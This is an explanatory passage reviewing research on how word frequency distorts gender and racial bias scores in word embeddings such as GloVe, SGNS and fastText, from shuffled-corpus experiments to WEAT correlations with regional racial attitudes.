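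In all three embeddings, the average cosine was highest when both words were very common. In GloVe, words of similar frequency also had moderate to high cosines, whether they were common or rare, while a word that occurs a million times and one that occurs a hundred times had a low cosine.

These patterns might reflect real language, since common words could be more alike in meaning, or at least in the variety of contexts they share. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled all the words in the corpus and trained the embeddings again. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but makes its neighbours in the text random. If frequency had no influence, every combination of groups should have the same average cosine.

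The average cosines still differed with word frequency. Words that occur about 10,000 times or more had high cosines with one another in all three embeddings. Averages for other combinations of frequencies tended to be lower, in a pattern that depended on the method. In SGNS, for example, rare words had low cosines with each other. Four more random shuffles gave the same overall result, as did measuring the distance between vectors instead of the angle.

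The team also examined the principal components of 100 words from each frequency group, scaling every vector to length 1 so that only direction could matter. In the original corpus, the first two components were strongly related to frequency, in line with Mu and Viswanath's result. The relationship was even clearer in the shuffled corpus, where common and rare words fell in separate regions.

The experiment shows that frequency alone can make some words more similar than others, but not how much of the similarity between "nurse" and "she" comes from frequency in ordinary text, where context also affects similarity. The averages also describe random pairs of words, most of which are unrelated. For a particular pair, a strong connection in meaning could easily outweigh the effect of frequency, and such a connection is most likely between a word and its nearest neighbours.

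### Different settings

To test whether the effect came from one training setting, Valentini and colleagues repeated the shuffled experiment with 78 combinations of settings: 6 for GloVe, 36 for SGNS and 36 for fastText. They varied the context window (2, 5 or 10 words) and whether to add each word's context vector to its word vector. For SGNS and fastText, they also varied the number of random pairs (1, 5 or 15) and whether to draw random contexts in proportion to word frequency or to frequency raised to the power of 3/4.

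To summarise each result in one number, they measured how far the average cosines of the different frequency combinations strayed from the overall average:

RMSE = √ [ mean of (average cosine of a combination − overall average)² ]

A value of zero would mean that frequency makes no difference. When the team randomly shuffled the cosines among the word pairs and recalculated the measure, it was low, as expected. With the real cosines, it was high in all 78 cases. No setting made the effect on cosines significantly stronger or weaker.

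The effect remained when the program drew contexts by plain frequency, which removes the extra ¼ log P(c) from the SGNS target, so that term doesn't explain it. The effect also remained with only one random pair for each real one, so it doesn't depend on the many random pairs that create a strong cone.

### Why common words end up together

Valentini and colleagues explain this by the amount of data behind each vector. Shuffling gives every word the same expected mix of contexts, but a rare word has only a small sample of that mix. If a certain context word makes up one word in a thousand, a common word with a million neighbouring words will appear with it about 1,000 times, give or take 3%. A rare word with only a thousand neighbours will appear with it once on average, but has a 37% chance of never doing so and a 26% chance of doing so at least twice. The mix of contexts is therefore nearly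 the same for all common words, but varies by chance among rare words.

The researchers suggest that common words appear in such evenly mixed contexts that their vectors depend almost entirely on a shared "frequency dimension" and end up close together. The vectors of rare words stay scattered because chance differences in their contexts move them in different directions.

In a simplified version, each vector is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a random part at right angles to everything else. If the random part has length 0.5 for common words and 2 for rare words, the cosine between two common words is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Between two rare words it is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and between a common and a rare word it is 0.4. None of these words are related in meaning. The numbers are invented, but they match the main features of the SGNS result.

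The factorisation suggests that the SGNS target could produce the shared part, but the target alone can't explain the effect. In a shuffled corpus the expected PMI of every pair is zero, so with random contexts drawn by plain frequency and k set to 5, the target is −log 5, or −1.61, in every cell. The simplest way to fit such a matrix is to give all words the same vector and all contexts a vector pointing the opposite way. When k is 1, the target is zero and gives no reason for a shared direction, yet Valentini and colleagues found the effect with that setting too.

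After the first epoch, or complete pass through the shuffled corpus, the SGNS vectors for rare words were fairly similar to one another. In later epochs frequency became more prominent, and by the last one it was the main difference between the vectors. The researchers thought that the rare words' vectors had probably moved very little from their starting positions in the first epoch. That can't fully explain the similarity, because random starting vectors with hundreds of numbers have cosines near zero. The pushes that Mimno and Thompson described may have contributed, since starting vectors are very short and even a few pushes in a common direction could line them up.

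Later work gives some support to the idea that rare words keep traces of their starting positions. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that the vectors of most rarer words remained correlated with their random starting values, while training completely reshaped those of frequent words. This leftover randomness would scatter rare words much as chance variation in their contexts would. However, the evidence comes from language models, not SGNS.

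The similarities, the principal components and the changes between epochs are measurements, but the mechanism is a proposed explanation, which Valentini and colleagues present cautiously as an intuition about what "might" occur. They did not vary the number of updates separately from the variety of contexts, so their results don't show which matters more. Their account also fits SGNS best, and it doesn't explain why rare words in GloVe, trained on the original corpus, were similar to other rare words.

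### Removing frequency before gender

If frequency affects the directions of vectors, it could also disturb the gender direction. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Double-Hard Debias* by duplicating sentences that contain "boy" and retraining GloVe, which made the word more frequent without changing its contexts. The difference between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". Its direction relative to the other gender pairs also changed more than theirs did. They saw a similar effect with "daughter".

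The team concluded that one should remove frequency before subtracting the gender direction. Their method, Double-Hard Debias, first subtracts the average vector and calculates the principal components. It tests each component by removing it from the 500 most male and 500 most female words, subtracting the gender direction as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, and sorting the words into two clusters. It then takes the component whose removal makes the clusters match gender least, removes it from the whole embedding, and subtracts the gender direction.

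The table shows how well the clusters matched the words' original gender associations. Random clusters would score 50%:

| | 100 words per gender | 500 words per gender | 1,000 words per gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, original | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GloVe, gender direction removed | 59.0% | 62.1% | 68.1% |
| GloVe, Double-Hard Debias | 51.5% | 55.5% | 59.5% |
| word2vec, original | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
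| word2vec, gender direction removed | 79.5% | 74.3% | 79.8% |
| word2vec, Double-Hard Debias | 71.0% | 52.3% | 56.7% |

Removing one extra direction clearly made the clusters less gendered, and GloVe's accuracy on analogies fell only from 70.8% to 70.4%. But the method selects that direction for its effect on the same kind of clusters, and every column includes words used in the selection, so the figures probably overstate how well it works. Sorting words into two clusters is also a fairly weak test, and Wang and colleagues did not report a classifier test like Gonen and Goldberg's.

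It is also uncertain whether the extra direction represents frequency, because the method doesn't use data on how often words occur. Wang and colleagues relied on Mu and Viswanath's finding that the leading components encode frequency. This makes the second component, which the method chose in GloVe, a reasonable candidate, but the case is much weaker for the eighth, which it chose in word2vec. A direction that separates sport from family life could have had the same effect on the clusters.

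If the removed direction represents frequency, some stereotyped words were close together partly because they are about equally common. If it represents a topic, they were close because of shared contexts, as in the experiments on debiasing and deleted sentences. Comparing the removed component with word counts would help show which it represents. Removing it hardly changed the result for first names. In GloVe, subtracting the gender direction alone reduced the WEAT effect for career and family from 1.81 to 1.55, and Double-Hard Debias, which removes both directions, reduced it to 1.53.

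## Do common words look male only because they are common?

Frequency alone can make common words look male. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, trained embeddings on a copy of Wikipedia with its words in random order. Common words were still more similar to words for men than to words for women, although no word had a meaningful context. This result weakens a 2022 claim that common words are closer to words for men because English has a "masculine default". It doesn't disprove the claim, because nobody has measured how much of the difference in ordinary text comes from frequency.

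### The evidence for a masculine default

Most studies of bias test a short list of words. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, tested the 100,000 most frequent words in two public embeddings of web text. One was a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words from 2014, and the other a fastText embedding trained on 600 billion words from 2017.

They scored each word w with a version of WEAT for single words:

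d(w) = [ mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B ] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together

A contains eight female group words (female, she, her, hers, woman, girl, daughter, sister) and B contains eight male ones (male, he, him, his, man, boy, son, brother). The word w leans female if d is positive and male if d is negative.

Of the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe, 774 leaned male, or 77%. The share was 65% for the top 10,000 words and 55% for the top 100,000. Since each of these groups contains the smaller ones, the pattern is clearer after separating them:

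| Frequency rank | Leaning male in GloVe | Leaning male in fastText |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 93% | 83% |
| 101–1,000 | 76% | 63% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 64% | 57% |
| 10,001–100,000 | 54% | 56% |

GloVe's 1,000 most common words still lean male when those with weak scores are excluded. About 300 of the words had an effect size (d) between −0.2 and 0.2, and 83% of the others leaned male. Strong associations were rare in both directions, with 49 words beyond 0.8 on the male side and 17 on the female side.

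Caliskan and colleagues concluded that text on the internet is mostly about men and the contexts in which they appear. They called this a masculine default, meaning that men are the standard case in the language. They also suggested that the lower figures for fastText might mean that the representation of women improved between 2014 and 2017. But the two embeddings differ in training method as well as year, and among the rarest words in the table, fastText leans slightly more male than GloVe.

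To see what kinds of words lean each way, the researchers then took the 1,000 most frequent GloVe words with a clear female lean (d of at least 0.5) and the 1,000 most frequent with an equally clear male lean, and used a program to sort each list into 11 clusters. The female clusters included cooking, fashion, health and sexual content. The male clusters included sport, engineering, religion, war and large technology companies.

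Adjectives were more common among female-leaning words, making up 113 of the 1,000 most frequent in GloVe, compared with 66 of the male-leaning ones. In lists of 10,000 words, there were 857 and 495. Caliskan and colleagues also used people's ratings of about 20,000 words. Female-leaning words tended to be rated more pleasant and male-leaning words more dominant, though the correlations in GloVe were weak. The female score had a correlation of 0.07 with pleasantness and −0.20 with dominance. Among the top 1,000 words, the correlations were 0.16 and −0.16.

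Some of the male clusters are hard to explain by what their words mean. One consisted of foreign words such as "del", "que" and "un", and another of numbers, dates and units such as "1500", "acres" and "ft". Caliskan and colleagues suggested that numbers and dates might reflect men's association with history and science. Another possibility is that such words lean male because they are common.

Frequency also complicates the comparison of adjectives. Among GloVe's 10,000 most frequent words, 2,686 have a d beyond 0.5 on the male side but only 1,229 on the female side. The list of the 1,000 most frequent female-leaning words must therefore include many rarer words than the male list does. Rare words may differ from common ones in their mix of nouns, adjectives and numbers.

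### Common words in a shuffled corpus

Valentini and colleagues used the same 16 group words but only the numerator of d(w), so their score and d(w) always match on whether a word leans male or female. They sorted words into frequency ranges and calculated an effect size for each range by dividing the average score by the standard deviation of the scores.

They began with two public embeddings, then trained GloVe and SGNS on the English Wikipedia of April 2021, using the 222,144 words that occur at least 100 times. Finally, they shuffled the corpus five times, retrained the embeddings after each shuffle, and averaged each word's five scores.

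| | GloVe | SGNS |
|---|---|---|
| Public embeddings | Top 3,200 words or so lean male, with large effects; rarer words lean female | Top 100 words lean strongly male; rarer words lean slightly female |
| Wikipedia | The more common the words, the more male they are on average | Common words lean male, with medium to large effects |
| Shuffled Wikipedia | Common words lean male; rare words lean female | Common words lean male; rare words lean slightly male |

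In the shuffled corpora, the male lean grew with frequency and was large for words that occur about 10,000 times or more. Nearly 12,000 words in Wikipedia are that common, so frequency alone can produce a male lean throughout the top 10,000 words, where Caliskan and colleagues found the largest male majorities.

The large effect size shows that common words lean male consistently, but the lean of each word could still be small. Averaging five shuffles removes some of the chance variation between words, which makes the standard deviation smaller, so the effect size can be large even when the two average cosines are close.

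Valentini and colleagues suggest that the scores reflect the male group words being more frequent than the female ones. In their corpus, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. The eight male words together occur 24.8 million times and the female words 8.4 million times, and shuffling does not change these counts.

However, the score gives every group word equal weight, so the rarest ones matter as much as the common pronouns. "Hers" occurs only 5,706 times, while the rarest male word, "boy", occurs 124,326 times. By geometric mean, which keeps a few huge counts from dominating, the male words are about three times as common as the female ones, but only 1.8 times as common if "hers" is left out. "Hers" might therefore cause a good part of the effect, but the researchers did not report results without it.

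### Thinning out "he"

If the imbalance between the group words causes the lean, reversing the imbalance should reverse the lean. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia with its normal word order. They used "she" and "he" as the only group words so they could attribute any change to a single word.

The researchers deleted sentences containing "he" at random until the word occurred only 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 times. They chose sentences at random to avoid systematically changing the mix of contexts around "he". The count for "she" fell only slightly, from about 3.5 million to 3.3 million. They then retrained the embeddings and scored 4,384 words that people had rated in earlier research by how masculine or feminine they seem.

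GloVe changed the most. Common words moved towards whichever pronoun was more frequent, and rare words moved towards the less frequent one. When "he" was rare enough, "war", "battle" and neutral words such as "new" and "art" leaned female. These four words leaned more female than "hostess". The rare word "lioness" could look more male than "wrestler". Words that are gendered by definition, such as "daughter" and "grandpa", shifted in the same way.

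In SGNS, only the most common words changed much, becoming more female as "he" became rarer. In fastText, words of every frequency became more female, until all of them leaned female. A researcher who looked at a single word in that embedding might think it was strongly associated with women, when the whole vocabulary leaned the same way. The fastText result could also explain why a small majority of even the rarer words in the public fastText embedding leaned male.

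When the team instead removed some occurrences of "she", common words in both GloVe and SGNS again moved towards the more frequent pronoun, while rarer words in GloVe moved towards the less frequent one. FastText behaved differently, and the researchers had no explanation for this.

The text in the most extreme version of the experiment is far from normal, with "she" over 300 times as common as "he". In the original Wikipedia, "he" is 3.3 times as common as "she". The mildest version is more realistic because it nearly mirrors that imbalance, with "she" 3.4 times as common as "he". The results for "war" and "battle" show what can happen when "he" becomes rare enough, but not how far an ordinary imbalance would move those words.

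The team repeated the experiment with other group words, comparing "african" with "european" for ethnicity and "rich" with "poor" for affluence. They again reduced one word of each pair, "european" or "poor", to 100,000 and then 10,000 occurrences. They also increased it to a million by duplicating sentences. Scores in each frequency range changed in much the same way as they had for gender. The problem could therefore affect any comparison between a common group word and a rarer one, not just comparisons between pronouns.

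### The equal-frequency condition

Ethayarajh and colleagues had already proved that differences in frequency can distort WEAT, although they proposed a different mechanism. They considered a word w that is equally associated with two group words x and y, so that its dot products with their vectors are the same. Call this dot product m. The difference between the cosines is then

cos(w, x) − cos(w, y) = (m / |w|) · (1/|x| − 1/|y|)

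Unless m is zero, this is zero only if the vectors for x and y have the same length. Ethayarajh and colleagues assumed, as in the model of Arora and colleagues, that a vector's squared length increases linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Equal lengths then require equal frequencies, so WEAT can score a neutral word as neutral only if the two group words are equally common. The proof covers one word per group in an SGNS embedding that reproduces the PMI matrix exactly. Ethayarajh and colleagues argued that the same condition applies to GloVe.

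They thought the problem would often go unnoticed with gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most corpora. In Wikipedia, however, "man" occurs 1.9 times as often as "woman".

Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 4 and a dot product of 4 with both pronouns. If "he" has length 5 because it is more common and "she" has length 4, the cosines are

cos(w, he) = 4 / (4 × 5) = 0.20

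cos(w, she) = 4 / (4 × 4) = 0.25

The neutral word leans towards "she", the rarer pronoun, whereas Valentini and colleagues found that common words lean towards "he". Vector length alone would also produce a larger gap for words with shorter vectors, which are the rare words under the same assumption. In the shuffled corpora, however, the male lean grew with frequency.

The direction would reverse if m were negative. With a dot product of −4, the cosines would be −0.20 and −0.25, and the word would lean towards "he". But Mimno and Thompson found that SGNS word vectors point in broadly similar directions, so their dot products are mostly positive.

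| | Common words lean towards | Rare words lean towards |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from length alone | The rarer group words | The rarer group words |
| SGNS, shuffled corpus | The more common group words | The more common group words, slightly |
| GloVe, shuffled corpus | The more common group words | The rarer group words |
| fastText, "he" made very rare | The more common group word | The more common group word |

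The assumption about length may also be wrong, and "he" may have the shorter vector, since the link between length and frequency is fairly weak in word2vec and GloVe. But with positive dot products, length would still pull common and rare words in the same direction, so it couldn't explain their opposite results in GloVe. The proof correctly identifies a condition that WEAT needs, but vector length isn't enough to explain the observed lean.

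### A shared frequency dimension

A better explanation is the shared "frequency dimension" that Valentini and colleagues proposed, which affects the direction of vectors. The simplified model from the previous section shows how it could create a male lean. Each vector has a shared part of length 1 and a random part at right angles to everything else. Suppose the random part has length 0.25 for "he" and 0.5 for "she", because "he" is more common. For two neutral words, the cosines are:

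| | Length of random part | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Rare word | 2 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

Both words lean male, and the more common one leans more strongly. SGNS produced this pattern in the shuffled corpora. These lengths are invented, and the real difference in length between "he" and "she" may be much smaller, since both occur millions of times. The difference between "hers" and the male words is probably larger.

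This model cannot explain why rare words lean female in GloVe. In GloVe embeddings of ordinary Wikipedia text, words of similar frequency tend to have similar vectors, even when both are rare. If the same is true in shuffled text, it would pull rare words towards the rarer group words, which are mostly female. An explanation therefore seems to require that frequency affects the direction of word vectors, though the effect may differ between methods. Researchers could test this by removing the frequency dimension from the shuffled embeddings and checking whether the male lean disappears.

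### A score based on counts

Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring bias from co-occurrence counts. One such score is the log ratio that Valentini and colleagues used in 2021 to compare occupations in Wikipedia. With A as the female words and B as the male words, it is

PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

The frequency of x cancels out in the subtraction. The frequencies of the group words do not matter either, because P(x | A) is the share of A's contexts that are x, and that share does not change if A becomes more common but keeps the same mix of contexts.

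In the invented corpus from the first section, "nurse" occurs 40 times among the 10,000 contexts of "she" and 40 times among the 40,000 contexts of "he". The shares are 0.4% and 0.1%, so the ratio is 4. If randomly deleting uses of "he" leaves a tenth of them, "nurse" will occur about 4 times in the remaining 4,000 contexts, so its share will still be about 0.1% and the ratio about 4.

Thinning removes data, which makes the estimate less certain but does not turn "nurse" into a male word. The 95% confidence interval given earlier relies on the ratio of shares being nearly the same as an odds ratio, which holds when x makes up only a small part of the contexts. For "nurse", the interval runs from 2.6 to 6.2 in the original corpus and from 1.4 to 11.2 after thinning.

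Researchers can also use each score's margin of error to give precise scores more weight. When Valentini and colleagues did so, the correlation between occupations' scores and women's share of those jobs rose from 0.69 to 0.79, but the corresponding correlation for first names that both sexes use fell from 0.78 to 0.75.

Valentini and colleagues found no clear relationship between this score and frequency in either the ordinary or the shuffled Wikipedia. The scores of rare words varied more, as expected from small counts. Words in every frequency range leaned male on average, but the effect sizes were small. Because the same lean appears in shuffled text, it can't be good evidence of a masculine default.

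The logarithm may cause some of this lean. Chance variation lowers the average logarithm of a count, especially when the count is small. If a count is equally likely to be 1 or 3, its average is 2, but its average logarithm is the logarithm of 1.73. If it is equally likely to be 9 or 11, its average is 10 and its average logarithm is the logarithm of 9.95. The female words are rarer than the male words, so other words occur near them less often, and chance variation lowers the female scores more. This could matter for rare words, but it would have almost no effect on the most common ones.

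The score's main drawback is that it measures only first-order association. If writers describe nurses and women in the same vocabulary but rarely mention them together, the score will miss the connection. It also treats synonyms as unrelated, so Valentini and colleagues recommend adding more group words to cover different ways of referring to the same group. The experiments on debiasing showed that much of the stereotyping in embeddings comes from shared contexts, which this score does not measure.

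The results from ordinary Wikipedia therefore suggest that, after correcting for frequency, common words don't co-occur with male words much more than rare words do. Common words could still share more contexts with male words. The shuffled corpora show only that a male lean can arise without such shared contexts.

### Whether the scarcity of "she" is itself a bias

One could reply that the imbalance between "he" and "she" is what a masculine default would look like. If a corpus mentions men three times as often as women, an embedding that reflects this isn't wrong. Caliskan and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which people liked things more after seeing them repeatedly, and judged names more famous if they had seen them before. They argue that appearing more often can make a group seem like the default.

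Valentini and colleagues agree that the imbalance is a kind of bias, but they argue that researchers should measure it by counting words. They want a score based on context to show whether writers portray men and women differently, which is separate from how often they mention each. For example, a corpus could mention women rarely but describe them exactly as it describes men.

Even counts need careful interpretation, because some of the extra uses of "he" do not refer to particular men. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) note in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* that writers have traditionally used "he" for a person of unknown gender. Embedding scores mix these uses with the effects of context and training. They also don't reflect the scarcity of "she" consistently, because in GloVe that scarcity makes common words lean male and rare words lean female.

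The fact that most of the most common words lean male doesn't by itself show that they appear in male contexts, because the same lean arises in shuffled corpora, where contexts are random. This applies to the 77% figure, although Valentini and colleagues shuffled Wikipedia, not the web text behind that figure. Caliskan and colleagues could not have run the shuffling test on their embeddings because they did not have the original corpora.

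Shuffling doesn't refute the differences in topic between words on the male and female sides. A shuffled corpus keeps its word frequencies but has no topics, so frequency alone can't place cooking words on the female side and engineering words on the male side. Frequency could still move nearly neutral words from one side to the other, which would change how many words lean each way.

Common words may in fact appear in more male contexts. Bailey and colleagues found separate evidence for this in a fastText embedding trained on more than 630 billion words of web text. They compared 30 words for people in general, such as "person", "somebody" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The words for people were closer to those for men than to those for women, with an effect size of 0.47. The results were similar after they removed words such as "he" and "man", which can refer to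 people of any gender. A set of 538 words for personality traits was also closer to the words for men, though the effect was smaller (0.29).

These comparisons also use cosine similarity, and Bailey and colleagues did not test the embedding on shuffled text. If the male words are more common, frequency could have produced some of the difference.

Another of their results is harder to explain by word frequency. Three raters classified 145 of the traits as stereotypical of men or of women. Words for men were about equally close to both kinds of trait, while words for women were closer to the traits stereotypical of women. Bailey and colleagues had predicted this asymmetry, reasoning that if men are the default, writers will use almost any trait to describe them. They found it again with 178 traits that thousands of people had rated in earlier studies. If traits were generally placed closer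 to the more common group words, both kinds of trait would be affected alike, so frequency could produce the asymmetry only if the two kinds also differed in how common they are.

### How the choice of group words changes the scores

The group words affect scores in other ways too. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 occupations in the Google News embedding with ten pairs of group words, including "she" and "he" and "gal" and "guy". They checked whether the pairs gave each occupation the same direction, male or female.

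The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.45 for cosine similarity and 0.42 for RIPA. Only about a quarter of the occupations kept the same direction with all ten pairs. With RIPA, "surgeon" was male with the pair "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". The form of the tested word could also matter. With cosine similarity and the pair "she" and "he", "surgeon" was male but "surgeons" was female.

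Some of these reversals may be trivial, because a score near zero can change sign after a tiny shift. But changing the word pair moved an occupation's score by at least one standard deviation about two-thirds of the time. Zhang and colleagues pointed to differences in how people use the words, since "gal" and "guy" are more casual than "she" and "he". They did not test how much of the disagreement came from differences in word frequency. Using eight words for each gender, as Caliskan and colleagues did, should average out some of these differences.

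Longer lists don't remove the problem. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier work. To test whether the choice of list mattered, they trained SGNS on book reviews and measured how close six published lists of female words were to unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results in reviews of romances but widely varying results in reviews of history and biography. Depending on the list, a researcher could therefore conclude that one genre portrays women more negatively or that the two hardly differ.

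Antoniak and Mimno also found that the way words are paired can affect the gender direction researchers extract. With the usual pairs, such as "woman" and "man", one direction accounted for much more of the variation than any other. When they paired the same female and male words at random, no single direction stood out. WEAT avoids this problem because it compares whole lists rather than pairs. Antoniak and Mimno recommend comparing several lists and checking the frequency of every word in them.

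Valentini and colleagues suggest reducing the effect of frequency by choosing group words with similar average frequencies, or by duplicating documents before training until the two groups are equally common. Both are difficult with long lists, and matching frequencies can change what the test measures. For example, "girl" and "boy" are the most evenly matched of the natural pairs in the WEAT lists, with about 142,000 and 124,000 occurrences in Wikipedia, but a score that relied on them would partly reflect how people write about children.

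## Are minority names near unpleasant words because they are rare?

Rarity probably explains part of the association between minority names and unpleasant words, but no experiment has shown that it explains all of it. The strongest evidence comes from a 2022 study of American tweets, *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, in which van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues found that WEAT scores for African-American names correlated across metropolitan areas with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation. All five correlations lost statistical significance once they accounted for how often the names appeared in each area's tweets.

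### How rarity could produce the association

The proposed explanation is that pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, names typical of the majority are more common than names typical of a minority, and embeddings place words of similar frequency together. Common names would then end up near pleasant words and rare names near unpleasant ones, even if people wrote about both groups in the same way.

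There is good evidence that minority names are rarer. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan had to drop some African-American names from their lists because the names hardly appeared in their corpus, and *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) did the same with a corpus of tweets. Newer name lists have a similar problem. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, ten volunteers rated the Black-coded names less familiar on average than the White-coded names (3.01 versus 3.95).

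The claim about similar frequencies is only partly right. In the shuffled corpora of Valentini and colleagues, common words were close together in every embedding, but rare words in SGNS had low cosines with one another. A rare name would therefore not settle among rare words. WEAT could still show a bias, as the simplified model from the section on frequency illustrates. Each vector has a shared part of length 1 and a random part that is longer for rarer words. Suppose the random part has length 0.5 for a common name, 2 for a rare name, 0.5 for pleasant words and 1 for unpleasant words:

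| | Cosine with pleasant words | Cosine with unpleasant words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common name | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Rare name | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Both names are closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, but the gap is larger for the common name. WEAT compares only these gaps, so its result would indicate a bias against the rare name.

The original GloVe embedding somewhat fits this pattern. Its African-American names were close to neither list, while its European-American names were slightly closer to the pleasant list than to the unpleasant one.

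### Are pleasant words more common?

Van Loon and colleagues cite two papers for the claim that pleasant words are more common, but one of them found almost no relationship between pleasantness and frequency. In that paper, *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015) paid native speakers of ten languages to rate about 10,000 common words per language, from 1 for the saddest to 9 for the happiest. The median word scored above the neutral 5 in all 24 corpora. More of the common words are therefore positive than negative, but this doesn't mean that people use each positive word more often. Average happiness typically fell by only about 0.1 points for every 10,000 places down the frequency ranking. Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2011), in *Positivity of the English language*, had already found that the distribution of positive and negative words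 was much the same at all frequencies in four English corpora.

The other paper does support the claim. In *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011) used people's ratings of 1,034 English words from earlier research, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The average rating was 0.05, close to neutral, but it rose to 0.31 when they weighted each word by its frequency on the web. The correlation between a word's rating and the logarithm of its frequency was 0.37 in English, 0.33 in German and 0.40 in Spanish.

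The two groups disagreed about methods. Garcia and colleagues thought that online raters in the earlier English research may have tended to answer positively. In *Reply to Garcia et al* (2015), Dodds and colleagues objected to word lists that do not match the most common words of a corpus. For English books, they found a correlation of 0.105 between happiness and the logarithm of frequency on a list they considered unsuitable. On the 5,000 most common words, the correlation between happiness and frequency rank was −0.042. Both figures indicate a very weak tendency for more common words to be happier.

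The choice of words may explain much of the disagreement. Garcia and colleagues used words that covered the whole emotional range evenly, while a list of the most common words contains many neutral words and few rare ones. WEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words are strongly emotional, so Garcia and colleagues' results probably apply to them better.

Even so, an average tendency may not hold for 25 particular words. "Party" and "sunrise" have the same rating, but "party" occurs 145 times per million words and "sunrise" only 7 times. "Sunrise" is on WEAT's pleasant list, where it counts as much as "love" or "happy". The unpleasant list also mixes common words such as "kill" and "death" with rarer ones such as "filth" and "pollute". Van Loon and colleagues did not report how often the words on either list appeared in the tweets they studied. Counting them would have tested this part of the explanation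 directly.

### Tweets from 214 metropolitan areas

Van Loon and colleagues began with a random sample of tweets from 2010 to 2014. They assigned each tweet to a metropolitan area using its coordinates or the location in the user's profile, and removed retweets to study each area's own language. They kept the 214 areas with at least 500,000 tweets, which together had 1.12 billion tweets.

Because half a million tweets is a small corpus for a word embedding, the researchers first trained a shared word2vec model on about a million tweets, drawn equally from all the areas. For each area, they then trained a copy of this model further on 500,000 local tweets and ran WEAT on it. They repeated this five times and averaged the scores. The test used the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words of Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, except those too rare to be in the shared model. A higher score meant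 that European-American names were more strongly associated with pleasant words than African-American names were.

They compared the scores with five measures:

- **Implicit bias** is the average result of the race IAT among volunteers on a public website.
- **Explicit bias** is how much more warmly the same volunteers said they felt towards European Americans than African Americans.
- **Racial resentment** comes from survey questions about racial attitudes, averaged over white respondents.
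- **Opposition to affirmative action** comes from the same national survey, also averaged over white respondents.
- **Residential segregation** is the share of one group that would have to move for the two groups to be evenly spread.

The first row of the table gives simple correlations. The others give standardised regression coefficients after controlling for other variables. The standard controls are poverty, population, population density, education, the rural share of households and the region of the country. An asterisk marks a result with p < 0.05:

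| Controlling for | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard controls | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

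The relative frequency of Black names is their share of all uses of the tested names in an area's tweets. Controlling for this share made all five correlations smaller, and none remained significant, although all five had been significant with the standard controls.

To see how such a control works, let w be the WEAT score, f the name frequency and y the measure of racial attitudes. The coefficient for w is then

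β = (r_yw − r_yf · r_wf) / (1 − r_wf²)

where each r is the correlation between two of the variables. Suppose WEAT scores and implicit bias have a correlation of 0.23, as in the table. If name frequency had a correlation of −0.5 with the WEAT scores and −0.4 with implicit bias, both invented, β would be (0.23 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 0.04. Areas with rarer Black names would have both higher WEAT scores and more implicit bias, which would account for nearly all of the original correlation.

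### The unexpected signs

Three of the five correlations had the opposite sign from what one would expect if WEAT measured hostility towards Black Americans. WEAT scores were lower where white residents expressed more racial resentment. This was a reason to doubt the scores even before the researchers controlled for name frequency.

Where Black Americans live could explain both the positive and the negative correlations. Black names were more common in tweets from areas with larger Black populations. In the preprint, van Loon and colleagues report that the size of the Black population accounted for over half the variation in how common the names were. An area with few Black residents would therefore tend to have a high WEAT score. It might also have a higher average IAT score, because the researchers averaged implicit and explicit bias over all volunteers, and Black volunteers probably favour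 European Americans less. If white residents of such areas also express less resentment, that would explain the negative correlations.

### How much name frequency explains

Van Loon and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that the bias they detected is "a complete methodological artifact". Controlling for name frequency reduced the coefficient for implicit bias by about three-quarters, but the coefficient for segregation fell only from −0.19 to −0.12. The segregation coefficient was also −0.12 with the standard controls, where it was significant because the margin of error was smaller.

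A coefficient that is not significant may still differ from zero. If −0.12 is not significant at the 5% level, its 95% interval includes zero and, because such intervals are symmetrical, also extends to −0.24 or lower. For the same reason, the interval for explicit bias runs from zero or below to at least 0.20, close to the original correlation of 0.23. With 214 areas, the study can't distinguish a complete explanation from a partial one.

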